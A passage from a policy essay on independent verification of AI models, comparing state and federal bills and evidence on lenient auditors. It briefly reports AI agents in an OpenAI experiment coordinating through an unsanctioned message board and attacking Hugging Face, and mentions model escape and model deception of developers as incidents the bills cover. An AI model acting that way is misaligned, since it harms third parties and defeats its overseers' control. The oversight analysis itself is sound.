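Many of these proposals resemble an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislatures and agencies lack the technical knowledge to turn what the public wants into workable rules for AI. They don't want to leave the job to industry either, because companies do not answer to voters. Their solution splits the work:

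1. The government decides what outcome it wants.
2. Private firms apply for a licence to act as regulators, each with its own methods.
3. Developers have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one.
4. The government monitors the results and can take away the licence of a regulator that fails to deliver the outcome.

A legislature might allow AI assistants to underestimate the urgency of no more than two in every hundred real chest pain emergencies, and also limit how often they send people to hospital unnecessarily. One private regulator might test every new model on thousands of invented patients, while a competitor might check samples of real conversations. If the competitor caught as many errors for less money, developers would switch to it.

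The government would still set the aims, as the Certification Working Group recommended. But developers would choose their private regulator, much as the reporters with the fake hip looked for a willing certifier in Europe. Hadfield and Clark rely on the licence to prevent a race to the bottom, so officials must be able to tell from the results when a regulator has become too lenient. For self-driving cars, they could count crashes. Harm from bad medical advice is harder to count, because a patient who waited too long may never tell the hospital that an AI assistant was involved. For a catastrophe such as a chemical attack, officials may have nothing to count until one has happened.

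Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary form of private regulation in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers could apply for certification from government-authorised private bodies, and those certified would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball saw this as an alternative both to a central AI regulator and to letting judges and juries set standards case by case. Hadfield and Clark would require developers to hire a private regulator, whereas Ball relies on the legal protection to attract them.

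Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted model legislation under which states would approve independent verification organizations (IVOs) and developers could choose to use them. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Fathom's co-founder and chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said fixed rules won't work because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, but a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" will work. Legislatures are slow, as he suggests, but if AI is hard to measure, it will also be hard to hold verifiers accountable for its outcomes.

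### Connecticut's pilot

Section 33 of Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), sets up a pilot that takes effect on 1 July 2027 and ends on 30 June 2030. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs to check AI models, and no developer has to take part. The pilot covers personal injury, property damage, privacy and "other harms", which is broad enough to include bad medical advice.

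An organisation that wants to become an IVO has to propose:

- the risks it will check;
- the level of each risk that it considers acceptable;
- metrics for each risk, with target levels and the data behind them;
- a way of checking that verified models continue to meet the targets;
- procedures for correcting failures, suspending a model's verification and avoiding conflicts of interest.

An IVO could, for example, offer to verify that assistants recognise heart attacks, with a target of 98 correct referrals per 100 test cases. That would be far closer to a seal for advice than anything the leading assistants carry now. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, Connecticut requires the verifier to name a target.

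The law departs from Hadfield and Clark's plan by having the verifier, rather than the government, propose the acceptable level of risk. Two IVOs could therefore propose different targets for chest pain, and a developer could pick the easier one. The department can prevent this by requiring the same target in the agreement it must sign with each IVO, which defines the risks covered and sets minimum standards for verification. But the department itself would then be deciding how to balance missed heart attacks against needless hospital trips, without guidance from the legislature.

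An IVO must also have a procedure for reassessing a model after a "material change", including a change to its training data, intended use or setting of use. UL could rely on clock radios of the same design being much alike, but developers often update their AI assistants. The law does not specify how large a change must be to count as material. Verification could become too expensive to maintain if every update counts, but if few do, the seal may describe a model that nobody uses any more.

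The commissioner who heads the department can suspend or revoke an IVO's approval on any of these grounds:

- its verification process is ineffective or misleading;
- it has broken its agreement with the department;
- it is not independent;
- a model that it verified caused the kind of harm it was supposed to prevent, and the harm exposed a serious weakness in its methods or standards;
- its continued participation would not be in the public interest.

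The ground based on actual harm lets officials act against a standard that is too weak, and American trademark law has no equivalent. A single missed heart attack would probably not justify action, since even a good standard allows some errors. The commissioner would need evidence that the IVO's tests were poor, such as a set of chest pain cases that left out the less obvious symptoms.

Developers may not find the pilot worth joining, because their main legal reward is being able to use the verification as evidence in some private lawsuits. The legislature also provided no dedicated money for the pilot in this section, and told the department to run it "within available appropriations".

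The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 18 months after it begins. A University of Connecticut institute will develop the criteria, which may include how many companies took part and whether the IVOs met their own targets. Before it can evaluate the pilot, the department will have to review applications, negotiate agreements and wait for the IVOs to assess some models. The evaluation may show whether companies want verification, but it is likely to come too early to show whether verification prevents harm.

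### California, Illinois and Virginia

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, although some essays from that July describe the bill as dead. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state senate had approved the final amendments 37 to 0, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the law. A press release from the sponsor's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney), calls it the first law of its kind in the nation, although Connecticut had already enacted its pilot.

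The final law gives the job of designating IVOs to the existing Government Operations Agency, whereas an earlier version would have created a state commission for AI safety. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for designation. It must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies, but its fee can't depend on the result.

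In California, as in Connecticut, applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, but California does not require anyone to say how much risk is acceptable. The agency will decide who is competent to assess AI. This makes the scheme a form of accreditation, like OSHA's programme for testing laboratories, except that AI has few standards to test against. The agency has to convene working groups to help identify standards, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

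SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO. It also says that the law is not a state endorsement of any AI system, and it requires the agency to post a similar notice about its criteria on its website. A developer could still advertise that a "state-designated" organisation had audited its assistant, and few customers would visit the agency's website to read the notice.

The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or dropping an IVO. It must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. Unlike Connecticut's law, SB 813 doesn't mention harm caused by a model that the IVO approved. The agency could probably treat such harm as a sign of incompetence, but it may not hear about it. An IVO's annual report to the state covers its methods, funding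 and governance, but SB 813 doesn't require it to include its audit results. If the agency takes all the time the law allows, the first reports won't be due until 2029.

Another California bill, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. As introduced in 2025, it would require them to enrol in a state registry before carrying out certain AI audits, and would give the public a way to report misconduct. A registry helps people find out who an auditor is and whether anyone has complained, but it provides little information about the quality of the audits. Virginia has so far chosen to study independent verification.

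Illinois goes further than California or Connecticut by requiring large developers of the most powerful models to have outside audits under SB 315, so demand for audits doesn't depend on customers asking for a seal. Like other state laws on these models, SB 315 mainly addresses catastrophic risks, so an audit under it probably wouldn't show how an assistant responds to questions about chest pain.

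### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to two committees the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into tiers, and the largest must also meet the requirements for the smaller ones. The revenue and spending thresholds apply to totals over the previous 36 months.

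| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government |
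| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

The annual auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, while the IVO checks whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough. A developer that followed a weak framework could pass the audit and still get a bad report from the IVO. The government would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would limit how weak they could be.

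The IVO's work would proceed as follows:

1. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, licenses IVOs after finding that they are independent of the AI industry and that their plans for assessing developers are adequate.
2. A very large developer hires one and gives it access to staff, systems and uncensored records.
3. At least once every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
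4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to say whether the response is adequate.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a copy, with secrets removed.
6. If the IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

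The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check an IVO's findings. This lets the government catch a lenient verifier before a disaster happens. The access rules are a clear improvement on the audits at PIP, because an IVO could ask for any records it reasonably needed and would have to report any serious limits on what it saw. The IVO would also examine models that a company uses internally but has not released.

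Unlike a European notified body, an IVO cannot stop a release. A developer with a bad report could go ahead unless the government intervened. The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, withholding access or missing a required report. The bill itself sets no penalty for rejecting the IVO's advice, but it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

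The Secretary of Commerce would have the power to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use in an emergency. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day.

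IVOs would have trouble applying the bill's definition of adequate safety. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An IVO might have to weigh possible medical discoveries against a small chance that the same model helps someone make a biological weapon, and two competent IVOs could easily disagree. A model could also become acceptable because it was more useful, even if it was no less dangerous.

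The bill gives IVOs a good reason to report problems. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified had inadequate precautions. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. Losing the licence would be the main penalty for careless work, because the bill would make IVOs immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes.

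### What the bill leaves out, and who would do the work

The FRONTIER Act would do almost nothing about the quality of ordinary advice. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as help with a chemical weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out with little human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. The definition would not cover an assistant telling hundreds of people with heart attacks to wait until morning, or helping a poisoner kill a relative with ordinary medicines. The bill would mainly protect people from rare, very large harms, many of which would fall on people who had never used the model.

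Like Europe's medical device rules, the bill depends on having enough qualified certifiers. Very large developers would have at least a year to hire an IVO, starting only when the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. This reduces the risk of a queue like Europe's, but if no suitable IVO applied, the duty to hire one would never begin. Congress's audit office would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

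The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a policy blueprint that relied on private assessors. It suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry, since there are only about five leading developers. This is a strong objection to using regulatory markets for catastrophic risk, because five customers can't support much competition, and a verifier that lost one of them would lose a large part of its market. The objection is weaker for ordinary advice, where thousands of companies build products on AI models and no agency could examine them all.

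The July bill would also have stopped states from placing new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reports concerning catastrophic risk. Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 and similar laws in California and New York among the bill's targets. The schemes in Connecticut and California would probably have survived because they are voluntary.

In return, the states would have got a federal law that borrowed a good deal from theirs. The FRONTIER Act included developers with revenue of $50 million or less and counted a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident. Its forerunner, the Great American AI Act, did neither, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

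### The revised bill and its rivals

By early December 2026, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and there were two other proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the revised FRONTIER Act drops one of the July version's main concessions to developers. The bill has also lost its lead Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, at least for now, though Trahan says they are still talking.

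The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards and continues to rely on IVOs. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs but would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The agency would make that decision using evidence from the verifier, much as the FDA decides on a device using studies it did not carry out.

If the agency had too few staff, models would wait for approval under the MONITOR Act, including ones that could help patients, while under the FRONTIER Act they could go on sale before anyone in government had studied the IVO's report. MONITOR is the safer choice if a single bad release could kill thousands of people, because officials can't undo the deaths. For an assistant that gives slightly worse advice than its competitors, months of delay could easily do more harm than the release.

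The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, gives the government the most work. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, could also limit how fast companies increased their models' capabilities.

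Government evaluators would not depend on the developer for their next contract. But they would have to be good enough to find faults that the company's own experts had missed, and AI companies can pay those experts far more than a government can. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills but see its timetable as its biggest problem. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

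*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) describes a more lenient bill that Anthropic had circulated and Politico published that month. Evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Without licences, officials would have no simple way to remove a bad evaluator. Requiring the government to go to court first would protect developers from a mistaken or politically motivated ban, but officials would have to gather convincing evidence while the danger was already close.

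None of these federal proposals is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill that hasn't passed will lapse, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce them.

Some developers have voluntarily agreed to outside audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 under an accord with the White House. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). It could give auditors useful experience before Congress acts, but a company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment rather than a fine.

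The table runs from the schemes closest to a voluntary seal to those closest to agency approval.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who assesses the AI | What the government can do | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Introduced in 2025 | Registered auditors | Keep the registry and receive complaints | A public list of auditors |
| California SB 813 | Law, in effect from January 2027 | IVOs that the state designates | Suspend or drop an IVO | Voluntary seal with public accreditation |
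| Connecticut pilot | Law, running from July 2027 to June 2030 | Up to five IVOs that the state approves | Agree an IVO's targets; revoke its approval | Voluntary seal with public accreditation |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law | Outside auditors | Enforce the duty to have an audit | Mandatory private audit |
| Anthropic draft | Under revision | Unlicensed evaluators | Ask a court to block a model | Private evaluation with a court as backstop |
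| FRONTIER Act, July version | Since revised | Licensed IVOs | Revoke licences; suspend a model in an emergency | Mandatory private assessment |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | IVOs | Block dangerous models | Mandatory private assessment |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | IVOs | Refuse approval before release | Agency approval using private tests |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators | Set standards, test models and block their release | Direct agency approval |

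## Do certifiers go easy on the firms that pay them, and do agencies do better?

Connecticut and California will let AI developers choose who verifies their models, and the developers will typically pay for the work. PIP also chose and paid its certifier. The makers of most UL-certified products did the same with much better results, so being paid by the client doesn't by itself determine whether a certifier will be honest. Economists have measured how changing a checker's incentives affects factory audits, car emissions tests and credit ratings.

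### When honesty pays

Suppose a certifier finds that an AI assistant tells too many people with heart attacks to stay at home. If it fails the assistant, the developer may take its business elsewhere. If it passes the assistant, someone may expose the false pass. A certifier that cared only about money would fail the assistant only if

p × L > s × V

where:

- p is the chance that someone exposes the false pass;
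- L is what exposure would cost the certifier in lost business, damages and penalties;
- s is the chance that the developer leaves after failing;
- V is the value of the future fees the developer would have paid.

The left side is the expected cost of a false pass, and the right side is the expected cost of an honest fail. Suppose L is $5 million and V is $400,000. If the developer has few other certifiers to choose from, s might be 0.2. An honest fail then costs the certifier $80,000 on average, which is less than the expected cost of a false pass if p is above 1.6%. If the developer has many alternatives and s is 0.8, an honest fail costs $320,000 on average, and the threshold for p rises to 6.4%.

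These figures are invented, and the formula leaves out a lot. Many inspectors are honest even when it costs them money. But a certifier that fails one client may scare off others, which would make honesty more expensive than the formula implies. The formula is still useful for sorting reforms, because most of them change one of its four terms.

Harm from bad advice is hard to trace to an AI assistant, and even harder to trace to the certifier that passed it, so p is probably low.

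### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 its more heavily polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state's pollution board. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement. They took 473 factories and randomly chose about half for new rules that lasted two years:

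1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), which was enough to cover the work. Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than it would usually cost to take and analyse the samples.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
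4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To check the auditors' honesty under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of factories still under it. For particulates (soot and dust), the auditors had reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers', so many auditors had evidently made up a number that would pass without looking suspicious. Across all pollutants, the auditors wrongly reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

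The new rules cut false passes by about 80%. The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones improved most. That reduction is modest relative to the differences between factories, but few studies of auditing show any effect on the harm that audits are meant to prevent.

Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones. So the main problem was the terms on which factories hired auditors, rather than a shortage of honest auditors.

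Gujarat already had safeguards against false reports. Auditors needed qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, and an audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But officials thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review, so an auditor who lied was unlikely to be caught.

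Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced the new rules as a package. They argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, an auditor whom the factory didn't choose could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings. An honest report also had consequences, because the board could punish polluters. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the factories.

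Repeating an AI test should be easier than remeasuring a chimney's emissions. A second laboratory could put the same chest pain questions to the same version of an assistant within hours. The developer would have to keep that version available, and both laboratories would have to agree on which answers count as dangerous.

### What competition does to leniency

Supporters of IVOs expect competition to improve verification. Competition also gives a disappointed client somewhere else to go, which raises s.

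In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analyzed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 licensed testing stations in New York State, most of them garages that also repaired cars. The price of a test was fixed, so garages couldn't compete by charging less. But a garage that passed a car that polluted too much might keep the owner's repair business for years. For each additional rival within a fifth of a mile, a garage passed roughly one more in every hundred cars that should have failed.

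Garages with many neighbours might simply see better cars. The researchers adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the area. They then looked at cases where competition ought to matter less:

- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles were no more lenient when they had rivals nearby.
- Rivals had no clear effect on the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.
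- Rivals had almost no effect for cars built from 2001 onwards, because a stricter rule made the computerised test harder to rig.

This pattern is hard to explain unless garages were skewing results to keep customers. The finding about newer cars is the most encouraging one for certification, because the same garages, facing the same competitors, stopped going easy on customers when the test gave them less discretion. An AI verifier that can choose its own questions and grade the answers however it likes has a great deal of discretion.

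New garages responded to competition several times as strongly as established ones. That is worrying for AI, because nearly every IVO will be new. Licensing IVOs may not help much, since New York's garages were all licensed.

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, also earn their fees mostly from the firms they grade. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied Fitch's rise as a challenger to the two dominant agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. The researchers could compare industries because Fitch's share grew faster in some than in others.

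Where Fitch's market share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted default less accurately. In one of the comparisons, companies with "junk" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with safer ratings when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

The study was observational, so Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where defaults were hard to predict. That is less likely because companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, so it had less reason to protect one. In the formula, competition would then lower L as well as raise s.

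The evidence on credit ratings is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that competition weakened any tendency to inflate governments' ratings to win market share. Governments' finances get a lot of public attention, so an inflated rating may be easier to spot. If so, competition is least dangerous where outsiders can check the verdict, which they cannot do for medical advice from an AI assistant.

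Weil compares IVOs to the rating agencies that competed to approve bad securities before the 2008 financial crisis. He adds that a government able to police lenient verifiers would need much of the expertise it had hoped to do without. The Gujarat experiment partly answers this objection, because the engineers who caught false readings only had to repeat some measurements, not design a system of pollution control. A state could likewise repeat a verifier's tests on questions about chest pain, which have answers most doctors would accept, but it could not easily repeat a verifier's judgement that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

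### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, is a close precedent for a seal on an AI assistant. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private seals like TRUSTe's as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. Companies such as Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal.

Edelman (2009) argues in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* that a seal should raise a buyer's confidence only if trustworthy firms are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman examined about half a million popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software checked sites for spam, spyware and similar problems.

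By SiteAdvisor's measure, sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it (5.4% compared with 2.5%). The difference remained after Edelman accounted for the sites' popularity and looked only at those with downloads or sign-up forms, which had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

TRUSTe's seal may have attracted untrustworthy sites without making any site less trustworthy. A site with something to hide has more reason to buy a seal that suggests honesty, and a lenient certifier will sell it one. Edelman found signs that the problem grew over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 certified sites in January 1998 was untrustworthy by later standards, but 3.4% of 1,554 were in January 2006.

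TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and decided that none of them required a member to change anything. By one count, it had revoked only two certificates in ten years.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful site had to make changes first. Those figures suggest that TRUSTe did some checking, but not that it turned away the right sites. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured the wrong thing, since a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's privacy rules. But ordinary users probably took the seal to mean that a site was safe, so the seal's narrower coverage was itself a problem. Edelman's seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board was also a possible conflict of interest.

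BBBOnLine, a rival that examined applicants more carefully, did better. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the data were untrustworthy, although the numbers are too small to be sure that its seal indicated a trustworthy site. It built up a backlog and later closed the programme to new applicants, and websites preferred the seal that was easier to get.

The FTC eventually filed a complaint against TRUSTe, alleging that between 2006 and January 2013 it skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. TRUSTe had also become a for-profit company in 2008 without making clients stop describing it as a non-profit. TRUSTe responded that the missed reviews were less than 10% of the total, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

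The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved that March, banned further misrepresentations and required TRUSTe to pay $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review. According to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*, consumer groups called the sum "far too low to deter future violations". The agency replied that it was a significant portion of what clients had paid for the missing reviews. A certifier that has to return only a portion of the fees can still profit from skipping reviews, even if it is caught. Violating the order would be much more expensive, with a penalty of up to $16,000 possible for each violation.

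### Do public agencies do better?

If the FDA rejects a drug, the company can't apply to another U.S. agency instead, so the FDA doesn't lose a customer by saying no. In the formula, s is close to zero. This is an advantage over a private certifier, but companies can influence an agency in other ways.

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gave the classic explanation of regulatory capture. A rule that costs each consumer a dollar may be worth millions to a handful of companies, so the companies lobby for it and consumers hardly notice. Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because a government can do things they can't, such as keep out competitors. A captured agency may therefore be too strict with newcomers rather than too lenient with everyone. If large AI developers persuaded an agency to require audits that only they could afford, the rules would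 look strict while protecting those developers from competition.

Stigler's theory doesn't show how often this happens. When Ernesto Dal Bó surveyed the field in *Regulatory Capture* (2006), it had much more theory than firm evidence. The survey covers several ways industry gains influence, including lobbying, control of information, and the "revolving door" through which officials take jobs in the industry they regulate.

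An official who hopes for a job with a company personally has something like V at stake, even though the agency does not. Later studies of the revolving door have reached different results. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, studied 336 lawyers at the US financial markets regulator. They found signs that the prospect of private work made lawyers tougher, perhaps because winning cases impresses employers, but also some signs of leniency among lawyers who left for firms that defended clients against the agency.

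The difference may depend on why the future employer is hiring. A law firm may want an expert, whereas a company with a pending application may want a favour. Government AI evaluators would be tempted both to demonstrate their expertise and to do favours for companies that might hire them.

Agencies also take money from the companies they oversee. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA towards the cost of reviewing their products. A company can't get a better decision by threatening to pay someone else. But in return for the fees, the FDA agreed to meet deadlines, and it negotiates the terms with industry every five years.

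User fees from drug companies paid for more FDA reviewers and sped up approvals, which helped patients who were waiting for good drugs. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, the fees gave the whole industry a say in how long the FDA could spend looking for problems, but did not lead it to favour particular companies.

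Agencies also have the opposite bias, toward too much caution. The public is likely to blame an official who approves a dangerous product, but few people hear about a patient who died waiting for a useful one.

No study here compares agency inspectors with private auditors the way Duflo and colleagues compared two kinds of private auditing. Agency inspectors would not necessarily do better. Gujarat's High Court ordered private audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing.

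### Boeing and the 737 MAX

An agency may also lack the staff to do its own checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the work. They are supposed to represent the FAA, but the manufacturers pay their salaries.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives investigated and published its final report in September 2020.

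The committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers.

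Two Boeing technical pilots also deceived the FAA about MCAS, as the company admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department. So the FAA relied on people who had reasons to keep quiet, and it lacked information that might have led it to look harder.

Boeing could not choose another regulator, but that did little to protect the employees doing the delegated work, because they could lose their careers at the company. Under delegation, the conflict of interest came from the employees' pay instead of the agency's budget, so the public was less likely to see it.

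Flying was already very safe under this system, so the MAX case doesn't prove that delegation always fails. The FAA defended delegation as a way to use expertise it could not afford to employ. Congress kept the system in its 2020 reform but gave the FAA more control over who does the delegated work and banned manufacturers from interfering with it. A government AI regulator that relied on developers' own test results would need similar protections, because its approval would add little if it had seen only what the developer chose to report.

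### Credits, access and scope in AI evaluation

AI evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money. An auditor who loses a factory as a client can audit another one, but an evaluator shut out by a leading AI developer has few others to study.

In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity experiment attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. That summer, OpenAI let two staff members from METR, a non-profit evaluator, and a Redwood researcher investigate at its offices over a total of six days.

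METR (2026) took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment, but it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run the company's models. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, adds that the investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. That could be a problem if related models overlook the same things, but the shared family does not show that the investigators' model overlooked anything.

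The credits are a weaker incentive than a fee because METR couldn't pay salaries with them and the amount didn't depend on its conclusions. But an inquiry that needs hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing can't easily go ahead if the company under investigation refuses to supply it.

The limits on scope matter more. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry would cover, from 26 June to 13 July. The inquiry excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. METR disclosed these limits, so readers can allow for them. But even an honest investigator can miss the cause of an accident if it lies outside the agreed dates.

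Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators generous access. Redwood Research says the company shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let the investigators run its models at unusually high volume. According to a statement in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions except where they noted it. TÜV Rheinland never had comparable access at PIP. But unlike a firm facing a statutory inspection, OpenAI could have refused.

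Some evaluators now have longer-term access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

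Anthropic's promise not to veto reports is valuable because an evaluator's findings can embarrass a developer only if people can read them. The comparison with bank examiners is less convincing, since they work for public authorities and have a legal right to be there, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement. Staff who spend months inside a company may also come to see things its way, but they should be less likely to miss a problem than auditors who visit by appointment. Permanent access probably raises p, but it also raises V, since the evaluator has more to lose if the relationship ends.

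### Fee rules and pooled funding

SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result stops a developer from offering a bonus for a pass, the crudest form of pressure. It does not address the main incentive in the formula, because a developer that fails this year would pay the same fee as one that passes but could hire a different IVO next year.

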